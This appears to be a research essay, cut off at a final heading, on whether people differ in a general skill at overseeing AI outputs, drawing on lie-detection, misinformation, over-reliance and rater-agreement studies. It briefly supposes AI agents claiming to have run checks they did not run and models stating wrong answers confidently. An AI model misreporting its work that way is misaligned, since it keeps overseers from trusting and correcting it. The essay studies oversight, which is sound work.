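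The best-known evidence for professional skill comes from a 1991 study by Paul Ekman and O'Sullivan. Judges from several occupations watched a videotape of ten people describing their feelings, some of them lying. In Ekman's summary, only the Secret Service group did better than chance. Group averages can be reliable even when individual scores on ten items are not, but every group judged the same ten people, and the Secret Service group may have been good at reading only those ten. Charles Bond later challenged the data behind this study and another by the same team. Ekman, O'Sullivan and Mark Frank rejected the challenge in *Scoring and reporting*, calling it a "tortured re-interpretation" of a manuscript they had never published. The exchange gives an outsider little reason to trust either side's version of the numbers. Testing the same occupations on a new set of speakers would be more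 informative.

Others have claimed that a very small number of people, sometimes called wizards, are extraordinarily accurate at detecting lies. Large screening programmes will always find some high scorers. If 1,000 people with average ability each judge ten senders, about 20 of them will get at least nine right by luck. On average, fewer than one of those 20 would do it again on a second test of ten, so anyone who claims to have found an expert needs to retest them.

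In *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), Gary Bond (a different Bond from the meta-analyst) showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by people on parole, then retested the top scorers. Two correctional officers were over 80% accurate in the first assessment and 90% accurate in the second, with no bias towards judging statements true or false. This is the best evidence that such experts exist, since people who score well by luck seldom do so again. It is weaker evidence for a general skill, because correctional officers work with people convicted of crimes, and these two may have learned how that group behaves when lying. A few such experts would also barely affect the overall spread of scores, so they could exist even if Bond and DePaulo are right about nearly everyone else.

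*The ability to detect deceit generalizes across different types of high-stake lies* (Frank and Ekman, 1997) is the study closest to the question of a general overseeing skill. In it, 48 observers judged one group of men who might be lying about a mock theft and another group who might be lying about their opinions. Observers who were more accurate about the theft were also more accurate about the opinions, and a second experiment replicated this.

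That is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis. With 48 people, a correlation has to be about 0.28 or higher to be statistically significant, but two tests with a reliability of 0.13 could correlate at only 0.13 even if they measured exactly the same skill. Either the first result was partly luck, or these recordings revealed differences that most recordings don't. Frank and Ekman prefer the second explanation, and think the skill generalised because serious lies of both kinds cause emotions that show on the face. Accuracy was also related to recognising very brief facial expressions. If they are right, their observers had one skill, reading faces, that helped with both kinds of lie but would not help with checking a proof.

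### Later tests

Law and colleagues suspected that paying attention to what speakers say might keep people from using a talent for detecting lies from how they say it. They had 123 Australian students who weren't fluent in German judge whether people were lying in 12 German recordings. The students were right 45.4% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the reliability of their scores was 0.15. In a second study, 117 people in Germany judged 18 recordings in their own language. They were right 55.7% of the time, but the reliability of their scores was 0.03. Luck alone would have produced a spread of about 10.4 points in their scores, and the actual spread was 10.6.

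Both tests were short, but if people's real accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, the second test should have had a reliability of about 0.5. It was long enough to rule out differences of that size, though not differences of 2 or 3 points.

Law and colleagues also checked whether the people who were good at recognising lies were good at recognising truths. Skill should raise both scores, while a tendency to believe people raises the score for truths and lowers the score for lies. The correlation between the two scores was 0.18 in the first study, −0.14 in the second and −0.09 in the meta-analysis. The Australian students also took many other tests, covering intelligence, hearing, emotion recognition and personality. None of these was related to lie detection once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

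The claim that many ordinary people, or many professionals, have a marked talent for catching liars has not held up well. O'Sullivan's point about high stakes is still unresolved, as is one that Wright and colleagues make in a paper on lying and lie detection. They accept that existing studies show poor performance and no stable differences between people, but argue that these findings apply only to the kinds of test researchers have used.

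### What carries over to AI outputs

Those tests give judges very few usable clues. Law and colleagues' senders talked about things like their favourite music, their opinion on abortion, or whether they had skipped school, none of which a stranger can look up. If a task offers almost no clues, nobody can be much better at it than anyone else, however much people differ in care or intelligence.

An overseer reading AI-written text has no face or voice to judge, but can check much of what the text claims. Checking content helps even with human liars. Law and colleagues cite research in which judges who analysed the content of statements reached 71% accuracy, and other work in which interviewers made lies easier to spot by holding back their evidence until late in the interview. An overseer could do something similar by asking a model for details before opening the source it cites. People may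 well differ in how readily they think of such checks, but the standard lie detection experiment doesn't test this. The lack of differences between judges in those experiments is therefore poor evidence that overseers don't differ.

The large differences between senders are more relevant. In the German study, 90% of judges were right about the easiest sender and only 18% about the hardest. According to research cited by Law and colleagues, this is partly because some people look honest whether or not they are, so judges do badly with liars who look honest and truth-tellers who look shifty. AI models often state right and wrong answers in the same confident tone, which would make their wrong answers hard to detect for a similar reason. The share of errors a team catches may depend more on what it checks than on who does the checking, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' study of programmers.

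### Telling true news from false

Studies of misinformation are closer to oversight, because people judge whether written claims, usually headlines, are true. Researchers in this field often confused discrimination with response bias, so *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) used signal detection theory to reanalyse the original data from 31 American experiments. These included 256,337 verdicts from 11,561 people.

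Participants correctly judged 69% of the true headlines and 67% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.93, more than four times the d′ for detecting lies. The researchers' model, which also allows for differences between people and headlines, gives an average discrimination of 1.19. The table shows how several factors were related to discrimination and to people's readiness to call a headline true.

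| Factor | Discrimination | Readiness to call headlines true |
|---|---|---|
| Higher analytical thinking | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Greater age | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | 0.12 |
| More education | 0.07 (unclear) | 0.10 |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | 0.10 (unclear) | 0.29 |
| Headline seems familiar | 0.16 (unclear) | 1.03 |

The rows use different units, so we can't tell from them which factor matters most. They do show that some factors work almost entirely through bias. Familiarity makes both true and false headlines seem truer, although that row comes from only six experiments. Education had no clear relation to discrimination and made people slightly more trusting, so a manager who required a degree would not necessarily get better fact-checkers.

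The measure of analytical thinking was the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of its questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the person has to work out the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten comes to mind immediately. The question resembles a small oversight task because the person has to doubt an answer that looks fine. Sultan and colleagues caution that it isn't clear what the test measures. People who do well may be more careful, more intelligent or just better with numbers.

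People recruited through Amazon's MTurk also scored 0.60 higher on discrimination than people recruited through Lucid, another online panel. Sultan and colleagues suggest that the MTurk participants may have paid more attention or had more practice with such tasks. An employer who pooled applicants from both sources could easily mistake this difference for a general talent.

None of this shows whether an individual's score is stable. The most useful study on that question is *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), in which 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines, 40 true and 40 false. The average d′, which measures how well someone tells true headlines from false ones, was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.49 and a reliability of 0.68. After removing variation due to chance, the standard deviation was still about 0.40, or roughly 8 percentage points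 of accuracy for someone with no bias toward answering "true" or "false". Real differences between people therefore seem larger in judging headlines than in detecting lies.

Part of the contrast in reliability comes from test length. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that if Law and colleagues had used 80 senders, the reliabilities would have been about 0.54 and 0.12 instead of 0.15 and 0.03. The 0.54 is not far below the figure for headlines, but it is extrapolated from an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. Another advantage of headlines as a test is that other measures predict who does well. Discrimination correlated at 0.30 with cognitive reflection, 0.28 with actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views), and −0.25 with a tendency to find randomly generated, meaningless statements profound.

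### Does discernment carry over between topics?

Sultan and colleagues found that people were, on average, about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones on politics, COVID-19 and general health. But averages can't show whether the same people do well on each topic.

Hubeny and colleagues repeated their study with statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Cognitive reflection, open-minded thinking, the tendency to find nonsense profound and a general inclination to believe in conspiracies again predicted how well people told true statements from false ones, each in the same direction as before. But the 222 people in the second study had not taken part in the first, so nobody can check whether those who did well on one topic also did well on the other.

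We can roughly estimate the correlation between political and vaccine discernment from the predictors they share. Cognitive reflection and political discernment correlate at about 0.41 after correcting for unreliability. If the figure is similar for vaccines, and cognitive reflection is all the two skills share, they should correlate at about 0.41 × 0.41, or 0.17. The true correlation is probably higher, since open-minded thinking and reading ability could add to it. But the same trait could predict discernment in both topics even if the general factor is quite weak.

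Specific beliefs also matter. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (2026) found that belief in pseudoscience was the most important predictor of discrimination, although its effect was modest. Someone with such beliefs may be bad at judging medical claims but good at judging claims about elections. People in headline experiments also usually answer from memory and plausibility, so their scores depend on what they already know. An overseer who can look things up would depend less on that knowledge and more on noticing which claims to check.

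*Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* reports that people in all demographic groups were well aware of their own ability to tell true news from false. Kaufman and Murali's programmers lacked this awareness, so self-assessment may be a better guide to ability with factual claims than with code.

### Is susceptibility to persuasion a trait?

Some people seem to believe whatever they read. If this is a lasting trait, a manager would want to keep them away from persuasive outputs. Studies of lies and headlines partly support this idea. People judging whether others were lying differed much more in how readily they believed them than in how accurate they were. In Hubeny and colleagues' political study, the threshold for accepting a headline had a reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.68 for discrimination between true and false headlines.

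However, that threshold depends on the content. Hubeny and colleagues also measured myside bias, or how much more readily someone accepts headlines that favour their own party. On the scale of c, this bias averaged 0.66, while people's overall thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.50. So a person one standard deviation more trusting than average will typically be more sceptical of headlines favouring the other party than an average person is of headlines favouring their own. Whether someone seems gullible therefore depends heavily on which arguments the experimenter chooses.

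Personality traits did little to identify people who were gullible or partisan. None of the 15 traits that Hubeny and colleagues measured had a robust relation to either the threshold or myside bias across both of their studies. Sultan and colleagues found that better analytical thinkers were no less partisan, and if anything favored headlines that suited their politics slightly more. They advise caution about this result because the effect is small and large studies have failed to replicate it. Still, an overseer chosen for sharp reasoning could be poor at rejecting a bad argument for a conclusion they like.

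A person can also be hard to persuade but bad at judging arguments. Suppose an AI adviser argues for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Erin accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, while Farid accepts 30% and 20%. Farid accepts far fewer wrong answers because he mostly ignores the adviser, but Erin is better at telling right answers from wrong ones (her d′ is 0.84 and his is 0.32). Farid would still score higher in an experiment where the adviser is always wrong, as in one condition of Jones and colleagues' study.

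To find out whether resistance to misleading arguments is a trait, an experimenter would need to give the same people sound and misleading AI arguments on several topics, with each person liking half of the conclusions and disliking the other half. If d′ (how well a person tells sound arguments from misleading ones) correlates across topics, some people are better judges of arguments in general. If only c (how readily a person accepts arguments, sound or not) correlates, some people are just harder to persuade.

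## Studies of how people differ when they work with AI

No published study seems to have tested how well the same people catch flaws in several types of task and correlated their scores, though an obscure one may exist. Researchers who study people working with AI have mostly asked other questions, such as who gains most from an AI assistant or which interface makes people check more, so their results are only indirect evidence about a general skill for overseeing AI.

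Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI system that drew up a plan and wrote a draft. Before judging whether the output was ready, some people answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some answered what-if questions about changing one of its steps, and some answered both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance (going along with an AI system when it is wrong) the most, although participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. People's thinking style and familiarity with AI affected how likely they were to revise their judgement, but over-reliance depended mainly on the questions. All the tasks involved writing, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people who caught bad drafts would also catch bad code.

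### Ability alone and ability with an AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, asked whether solving problems well alone and solving them well with an AI model are the same ability. They used data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems both ways. People did 29 percentage points better with GPT-4o than alone, and 23 points better with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, though both models are now old. The small difference between these gains is consistent with a finding from *ChatBench*, a dataset of 7,336 conversations in which people answered exam questions with an AI model's help. In that dataset, how accurately a model answers alone does not predict how accurately people answer with its help.

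The analysis uses item response theory, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In a common version, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. Riedl and Weidmann's model estimates two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI, and separately estimates the AI's own ability. It also estimates each question's difficulty, so a person who happened to get easy questions doesn't look more able than they are.

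Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report a test of whether each person needs two ability scores rather than one. The test measures how well a statistical model predicts answers not used to fit it. Treating the abilities as distinct improved the prediction by 50.9 units of log probability, with a standard error of 10.2. The improvement is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

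However, "distinct" here only means "not identical". With enough data, this test would distinguish even two abilities that correlate at 0.9. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone still did best with an AI, although weaker people gained more from it. So the two abilities probably overlap a good deal, and a manager would want to know how much.

The same method would suit the four task types in this field. An experimenter could fit one model with a single overseeing ability per person and another with four, and see which predicts new verdicts better. The experimenter should also report how strongly the four abilities correlate, because a manager who knew only that they were distinct couldn't tell whether one hiring test is enough.

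Riedl and Rosas report a result that offers some support for a general skill. They divide the questions into those the AI could solve alone and those it could not. People who gained more from AI on one kind also tended to gain more on the other, with a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96). Simply copying the AI's answers would have produced gains only on the questions it could solve. Letting people's gains depend on question difficulty did not improve the statistical model, so a person's ability to work with AI seems to carry over between easy and hard questions. However, the questions were all of a similar form, and nobody had to check a program or look for false claims in a long persuasive essay. Performance also varied by subject, with people using AI doing best on moral reasoning and worst on physics.

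Riedl and Rosas found that perspective-taking, the ability to infer what someone else knows and thinks, predicted how well people did with an AI but not how well they did alone. They also report that people who scored zero on it got no benefit from the AI, but that estimate is very uncertain. Its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, which allows for a sizeable loss or gain. Perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment in the same person, and the quality of the AI's responses varied with it. What looks like a lasting talent in a single session may therefore partly be alertness or mood.

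### Why a good collaborator can be a poor overseer

Being good at perspective-taking might help an overseer guess where a model is likely to go wrong. But it may help people work with AI mainly by letting them explain what they want, which is of little use to someone who has to accept or reject a finished output.

Suppose Gita and Hamid each answer 100 questions with an AI model. Gita explains the questions so well that the model gets 90 right, and she accepts every answer. Hamid's requests are vaguer, and the model gets 70 right. He replaces 7 of the right answers with wrong ones and corrects 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Gita finishes with 90 right answers and Hamid with 78, so a study of collaboration would rank Gita higher. But Hamid is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of 1.28 compared with Gita's 0.

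The questions that the AI could not solve alone come closer to testing oversight, because people who accept the AI's usual answer get them wrong. But people can still succeed on these questions by improving their prompts until the model gives a better answer. A test of oversight skill has to give everyone the same outputs, chosen in advance, so that they all face the same flaws.

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence*, Ming (2026) had people forecast events with an AI model's help and compared their forecasts with those of a prediction market, where traders bet real money on the outcomes. Most people either deferred to the model, and so did about as well as it did, or used it to confirm a guess they had already made, and did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned with the model and matched or beat the market. Perspective-taking, intellectual humility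 and curiosity, rather than raw cognitive ability, set this minority apart. Ming calls the results of this small pilot preliminary and is preparing a replication.

If these habits carry over to oversight, both larger groups would do badly at it. People who defer would accept nearly every output. Those looking for confirmation would accept the outputs they agreed with, so their scores would depend on whether the experimenter's planted errors matched their prior beliefs. This is another reason to balance the conclusions in a persuasion test.

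### Knowing the answer and otherwise deferring

In an early experiment on overseeing AI, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked with an AI model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people alone. Participants described cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information, which sounds like skilled oversight.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data for *Confirmation bias* and came to a less hopeful view. On questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, people were less likely to answer correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the model. A replication of the experiment showed the same pattern. This suggests that much of the gain could have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. It doesn't prove that cross-examination does harm, since people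 may talk longer about the questions they find hardest.

An invented example shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, they get about 55 right. The model gets 70 right, and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the other 60, they get 40 + 42 = 82 right, more than either would get alone, without examining any of the model's arguments.

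This person would also appear skilled on a flaw-catching test. They reject 12 of the model's 30 wrong answers and none of its right ones, which would give a respectable d′. But if a better model gets 95 right and is wrong only on questions the person can't answer, the same person catches nothing. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, and Recchia and colleagues argue more generally that people's knowledge gives them less of an advantage as models improve.

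Broad knowledge could be mistaken for a general oversight factor. Well-read people would catch errors in several subjects because they know the right answers, so their scores would correlate across task types. The correlation would be real and might be useful for hiring today, but it would poorly predict who can oversee a model that knows more than they do, which is the case Irving and Askell cared about most.

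Recchia and colleagues tested people on questions that should be hard without specialist knowledge. In their first experiment, 192 people could talk with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of the questions right, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave them no overall advantage, but it made them more accurate when the model was wrong. In the second experiment, people researched the model's answers online, half of them with guidance from the model about what to look up. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. People's willingness to check may therefore be a poor measure of how many flaws they catch.

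### A common factor in using AI

Li, Deng and Chen (2025), in *From G-Factor to A-Factor*, tested people on a variety of tasks done with AI and looked for a common factor in their scores. They found one that accounted for 44.16% of the variance and called it the A-factor, after the g of general intelligence. Their three studies had 517 participants in total, but the factor comes from the first study, which had 85.

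The table shows how strongly the tasks would have to correlate to give this figure, if 44% is the share of a first principal component and every pair of tasks correlates equally.

| Number of tasks | Correlation between tasks that gives 44% | Share if the tasks were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.41 | 5% |

With 85 people, chance would raise the figures in the last column by several points, but 44% is still well above what unrelated tasks would produce. It also means that the average correlation between tasks can't be higher than about 0.44, however many tasks there are and whether the figure refers to a component or a factor.

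So the common factor is probably real and about as strong as expected for any set of mental tests that share a format. Part of it may be ordinary intelligence, since IQ predicted people's scores, as did education, previous experience with AI, and training. The sample was also too small to show whether some tasks group together. With 85 people, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.57, so one pair of tasks could easily look twice as closely related as another by chance.

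The second study, with 286 people, produced an 18-item test covering four aspects of using AI: communicating effectively, generating creative ideas, evaluating content, and collaborating step by step. Only evaluating content resembles oversight, so someone could get a high total score by being inventive and giving clear instructions. To learn about oversight skill from a battery like this, an experimenter would need to give people several evaluation tests with different kinds of content and correlate the scores.

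In the third study, 146 people took the test in a laboratory. According to *From G-Factor to A-Factor*, scores predicted how well people did on complex creative tasks involving language, but their predictive power varied by domain. This is a reason to be cautious about using the scores to choose people to check code. Experience may also help more with using AI than with checking it. It predicted the A-factor, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' small study, experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to catching hidden errors.

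### Questionnaires about checking

A questionnaire would be much cheaper than any of these tests. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) developed one with 13 items over six studies and 1,365 participants. Its three parts cover verification (checking the source and content of what an AI system says), motivation (wanting to understand how models work and where they fail), and reflection (thinking about the wider consequences of relying on AI). People's scores were reasonably stable when they took it again.

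The last study compared participants' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in a fact-checking task that used ChatGPT. People with higher scores checked more often, used a greater variety of methods and judged the claims more accurately. This is some of the most direct evidence that a lasting disposition helps people catch false AI outputs.

It concerns only factual claims, though, and accuracy depends partly on response bias. Lau and colleagues accept that different tasks require different critical thinking skills. Perhaps the willingness to check is general, but knowing how to check is specific to each type of task. A person who always checks citations, for example, may not know which inputs would break a billing program. This would fit Dissanayake and colleagues' study, in which the programmers mostly failed to think of the right check.

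An employer would also have the problem that job applicants know which answers make them look careful and have much more reason to exaggerate than research participants do.

### What people know about AI and what they think they know

Asking people how competent they are with AI is a poor way to measure their competence, even when they have nothing to gain by exaggerating. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies in which the same people rated their own AI literacy and took an objective test of it. The correlations between rating and test score were 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156.

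All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so a different questionnaire might predict test scores better. The largest study also reports inconsistent figures, since a correlation of 0.05 with that many people should have a p-value of about 0.02, but the published value is 0.11. In a fourth study, with 288 teachers, correlations between parts of a self-rating and parts of a test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. These caveats and the somewhat higher correlations do not make self-ratings a good substitute for tests. Unreliable measurement does not explain the low correlation either, because even if both measures had a reliability of only 0.70, the corrected correlation would be about 0.08. The objective test taken by the 514 people correlated at 0.58 with another objective test, so its scores were not just noise.

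Objective tests of AI literacy are more promising, although most of them measure knowledge about AI rather than skill at finding flaws. In a study of 83 people, scores on GLAT, a test with 20 multiple-choice questions, predicted performance on tasks done with generative AI better than people's ratings of their own proficiency with ChatGPT did. In another study that Verí reviews, of 800 adults in Israel, people who scored higher on "epistemic knowledge" about AI trusted generative AI less. Trusting it less may make people quicker to call an output flawed without making them better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

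Knowledge about AI may have one dimension or several. A 12-item test called AICOS-S covers six areas, including understanding AI, using it and recognising it. A one-factor model and a six-factor model both fitted people's answers very well, and an average of two items per area is too few to tell which is right. Verí recommends using only the total score because the scores for separate areas are too unreliable.

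Verí also looked for tests of whether someone can supervise AI agents, and found none that covers the whole job. The job includes limiting an agent's permissions, noticing when new evidence has made its plan obsolete, and demanding proof that it ran the checks it says it ran. A person could score well on a knowledge test and still accept an agent's claim that every check passed without asking for proof.

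### Whether over-reliance is a lasting trait

Some people seem to go along with wrong AI advice much more than others. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tried to identify such people quickly. Participants played a doctor treating sick aliens during a 20-minute shift, and each alien was a logic puzzle. The AI sometimes suggested a wrong medicine, and on some questions, called "probes", the researchers deliberately made its suggestion wrong.

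With two well-chosen probes, the researchers could predict with over 90% accuracy whether a person would be in the more over-reliant half of participants on later questions, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprising because two planted errors per person revealed little about the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. One possible explanation is that people settle on a policy. If half of them accepted 95% of wrong suggestions and the other half accepted 10%, a single probe would classify over 90% of people correctly. Differences in skill are usually more gradual and take many more items to measure.

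But the probes and the later questions came from the same short session and used the same kind of puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues doubt that over-reliance is a stable trait. They expect it to depend on the task, the form of the AI's help and how a person feels that day, and they note that earlier attempts to predict it from personality had little success. In their experiment, over-reliant people reported enjoying thinking less. Less over-reliant people felt they had put in more effort and felt more pressure, so the two groups may have differed largely in how hard they tried under a time limit.

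An experimenter could test whether over-reliance is a trait by putting probes into two or more task types and repeating them on another day. The experimenter would also have to score how people respond to sound suggestions, because otherwise someone like Farid, who mostly ignored the adviser, would look like an excellent overseer. The probes take little enough effort that an employer could use them during ordinary work, and the results would show whether a person who accepts code without checking it does the same with factual claims. If people's ranking on over-reliance changes from day to day, the better remedy is probably to change how they work. In a second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues improved over-reliant people's accuracy by adapting whether and when those people saw the AI's suggestion.

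### Knowing how good one is

People also differ in how well they know their own ability, and this affects how much they gain from AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, showed 732 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. For half of the photographs, participants in the treatment group also saw an AI model's estimate. They knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

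The researchers measured ability as the share of photographs on which a person leaned towards the right answer, and calibration as

calibration = −|average confidence − share of right answers|

Someone who is 90% confident on average and right 70% of the time has a calibration of −0.20. Someone who is 60% confident on average and right 60% of the time is less able but has a calibration of 0, the best possible value. The researchers estimated ability and calibration from photographs that people judged without AI, so the AI's help couldn't distort the estimates.

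Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the AI (for example, 6 points of accuracy instead of 5). People with low ability who knew it gained the most. But people with low ability also tended to be worse calibrated, so many of those who most needed the AI's help made poor use of it. Caplin and colleagues calculate that AI would have narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers by nearly twice as much if everyone had been perfectly calibrated.

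This is evidence that self-knowledge is useful to an overseer apart from skill at the task. But the participants had an unusually helpful AI. Its percentages accurately reflected how often it was right, and participants knew how its accuracy compared with their own. An overseer reading a confident but mistaken proof has neither advantage.

The measure also averages over all of a person's answers. Someone who says "70% sure" about every photograph and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. Overseers need to tell which of their verdicts are likely to be wrong, an ability closer to the metacognitive efficiency that psychologists have found to be partly general. Caplin and colleagues studied a single task, so they couldn't test whether calibration carries over to others. An experimenter who collects a confidence rating with every verdict could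 calculate both measures for each task type and see whether people who judge their own accuracy well when reviewing code also do so when assessing persuasion.

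## What existing rater data can show

AI developers and researchers already pay people to judge large numbers of AI outputs. If the same raters judged several types of task, researchers might be able to use their records to test whether overseeing skill is general, without running a new experiment. But most studies publish only how often raters agree with each other, which is weak evidence of how often they are right.

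### What agreement statistics measure

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high by chance. If two raters each accept 90% of outputs without reading them, they will agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater gave each verdict as often as they really do, but independently of the other rater. The two careless raters would have a kappa of about 0, and raters who always agree have a kappa of 1. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It works with any number of raters and with missing verdicts, and it can treat scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1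 and 5.

None of these statistics uses the right answers, so none of them measures accuracy. Working back from agreement to accuracy takes strong assumptions. Suppose half of the outputs are flawed, two raters each judge both flawed and sound outputs correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

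Each rater calls half of the outputs flawed, so chance agreement is 0.50, and

κ = (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36

Two fairly good raters can have a kappa of only 0.36. Under the same assumptions, raters with accuracies p and q have a kappa of (2p − 1) × (2q − 1), which is 0.36 for two raters who are each right 80% of the time and 0.64 for two who are each right 90% of the time.

Kappa also depends on how common flaws are. If only 10% of outputs are flawed, the two 80% raters still agree on 68% of outputs, but each now accepts 74%. This raises chance agreement to 62% and lowers kappa to 0.17, even though both raters are as accurate as before.

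When raters share mistakes, their agreement no longer reveals their accuracy. Suppose that one output in ten, whether flawed or sound, fools both raters, and that their errors on the rest are independent. If each rater is right 80% of the time overall, they agree on 82% of outputs and have a kappa of 0.64. Working backwards from that kappa with the formula would give an accuracy of 90%. Overseers are likely to share mistakes, because a fluent falsehood that fools one person will often fool another. Raters who secretly consult the same AI model would also share its mistakes.

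In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), people and AI models labelled the themes in a set of texts, and an expert judged the labels without knowing who had produced them. On several themes, the human coders agreed with each other fairly well, but the expert endorsed the AI labels more often. The expert could be wrong too, but the result shows that raters can agree on labels whose quality is open to question.

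In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people sorted web documents by subject, type and level, and each of them agreed more with two AI models than with the other people. The models may have been more accurate. For example, if people are right 80% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time, each person would have a kappa of 0.36 with another person and 0.48 with the model. But the same pattern would appear if the models tended to give the most conventional answer, whether or not it was right.

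### Agreement on AI outputs by task type

The most detailed recent figures on factual claims come from *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026), which took 958 claims from paragraphs that two AI models had written about 50 scholarly topics. Two volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree in the field judged each claim. They first decided whether it was specific enough to check, then whether a survey article and web search results supported it. The table covers the claims that both raters considered checkable. Its last column is calculated from the two before it.

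| Field | Claims | Agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 154 | 85% | 0.57 | 65% |
| Engineering | 102 | 72% | 0.39 | 54% |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 152 | 61% | 0.28 | 46% |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 116 | 69% | 0.19 | 62% |
| Arts and humanities | 130 | 73% | 0.06 | 71% |

The raters in engineering and in arts and humanities agreed almost equally often, but their kappas differ widely. The arts and humanities raters must have given one verdict, presumably "supported", to most claims, so they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. The two raters agreed on all 14 claims about the philosopher Frantz Fanon, yet the published kappa is 0.00.

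So the arts raters were not necessarily less accurate. Four raters who were each right 84% of the time, with independent errors, would produce these kappas if 98% of the arts claims and 75% of the engineering claims were really supported. The 98% figure is hard to believe, since the automatic fact-checkers in the same study gave the arts some of their lowest scores. But those programs had poor sources, and one of them used Facebook more than any other website for arts and humanities.

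In the physical sciences, chance agreement is below 50%, which can only happen if one rater accepted most claims and the other rejected most. The two raters agreed on only 3 of 20 claims about video diffusion models, a kind of AI video generator. They may have differed in how much support they required rather than in how well they could tell supported claims from unsupported ones. Some claims were also ambiguous. For example, raters disagreed about whether the claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" coatings for medical implants could be checked, since it includes no comparison.

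Raters of other material have agreed much more. In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of Hindi texts written by people and AI models, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.776 for factuality. Fleiss' kappa was 0.719 for fluency but 0.54 for whether a person or a model had written the text. The difference between 0.776 for factuality here and an overall 0.30 for the scholarly claims is too large for the choice of statistic to explain, so no single level of agreement applies to all factual claims.

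For open-ended writing, *RAVEL* (2026) had 36 writing experts score AI-written texts. Two experts scored each text, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.71. In *TaP* (2025), people chose the better of two AI responses or called a tie, and they agreed almost 80% of the time. This would correspond to a kappa of about 0.6 if they rarely called ties, or 0.7 if they used all three options equally. Neither study had raters judge whether a text was misleading. The CELS arguments described earlier are closer to persuasion, and their expert reviewers were unanimous on at most 82% of the sentences.

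Comparable figures for code and mathematics are hard to find, perhaps because researchers can often determine the right answer with test cases or a known solution. The "physical sciences and mathematics" claims were all about AI and computing, so none required checking a proof. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected real sessions with coding agents and measured agreement on how to label them, but labelling a session is a different task from finding a bug. For two of the labels, the second annotator saw the first one's choices and either accepted or changed them, which probably inflated agreement.

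### Why these differences can't reveal a general skill

Suppose Ines, Jonas and Kira correctly judge 95%, 90% and 85% of code outputs, and 70%, 65% and 60% of persuasive ones. If their errors are independent and half the outputs of each kind are flawed, the average kappa between them is 0.64 for code and 0.09 for persuasion. That gap is larger than the one between life sciences and arts, but Ines is still the most accurate and Kira the least accurate on both tasks.

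If their order on persuasion were reversed, so that Kira was right 70% of the time and Ines 60%, the average kappas would still be 0.64 and 0.09, but the best code checker would be the worst judge of persuasion. Average agreement reflects the difficulty of the material, the clarity of the instructions and the overall ability of the raters. To find out whether the same people do well on both tasks, an analyst needs to compare each person's results on the two.

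### How to reuse rater data

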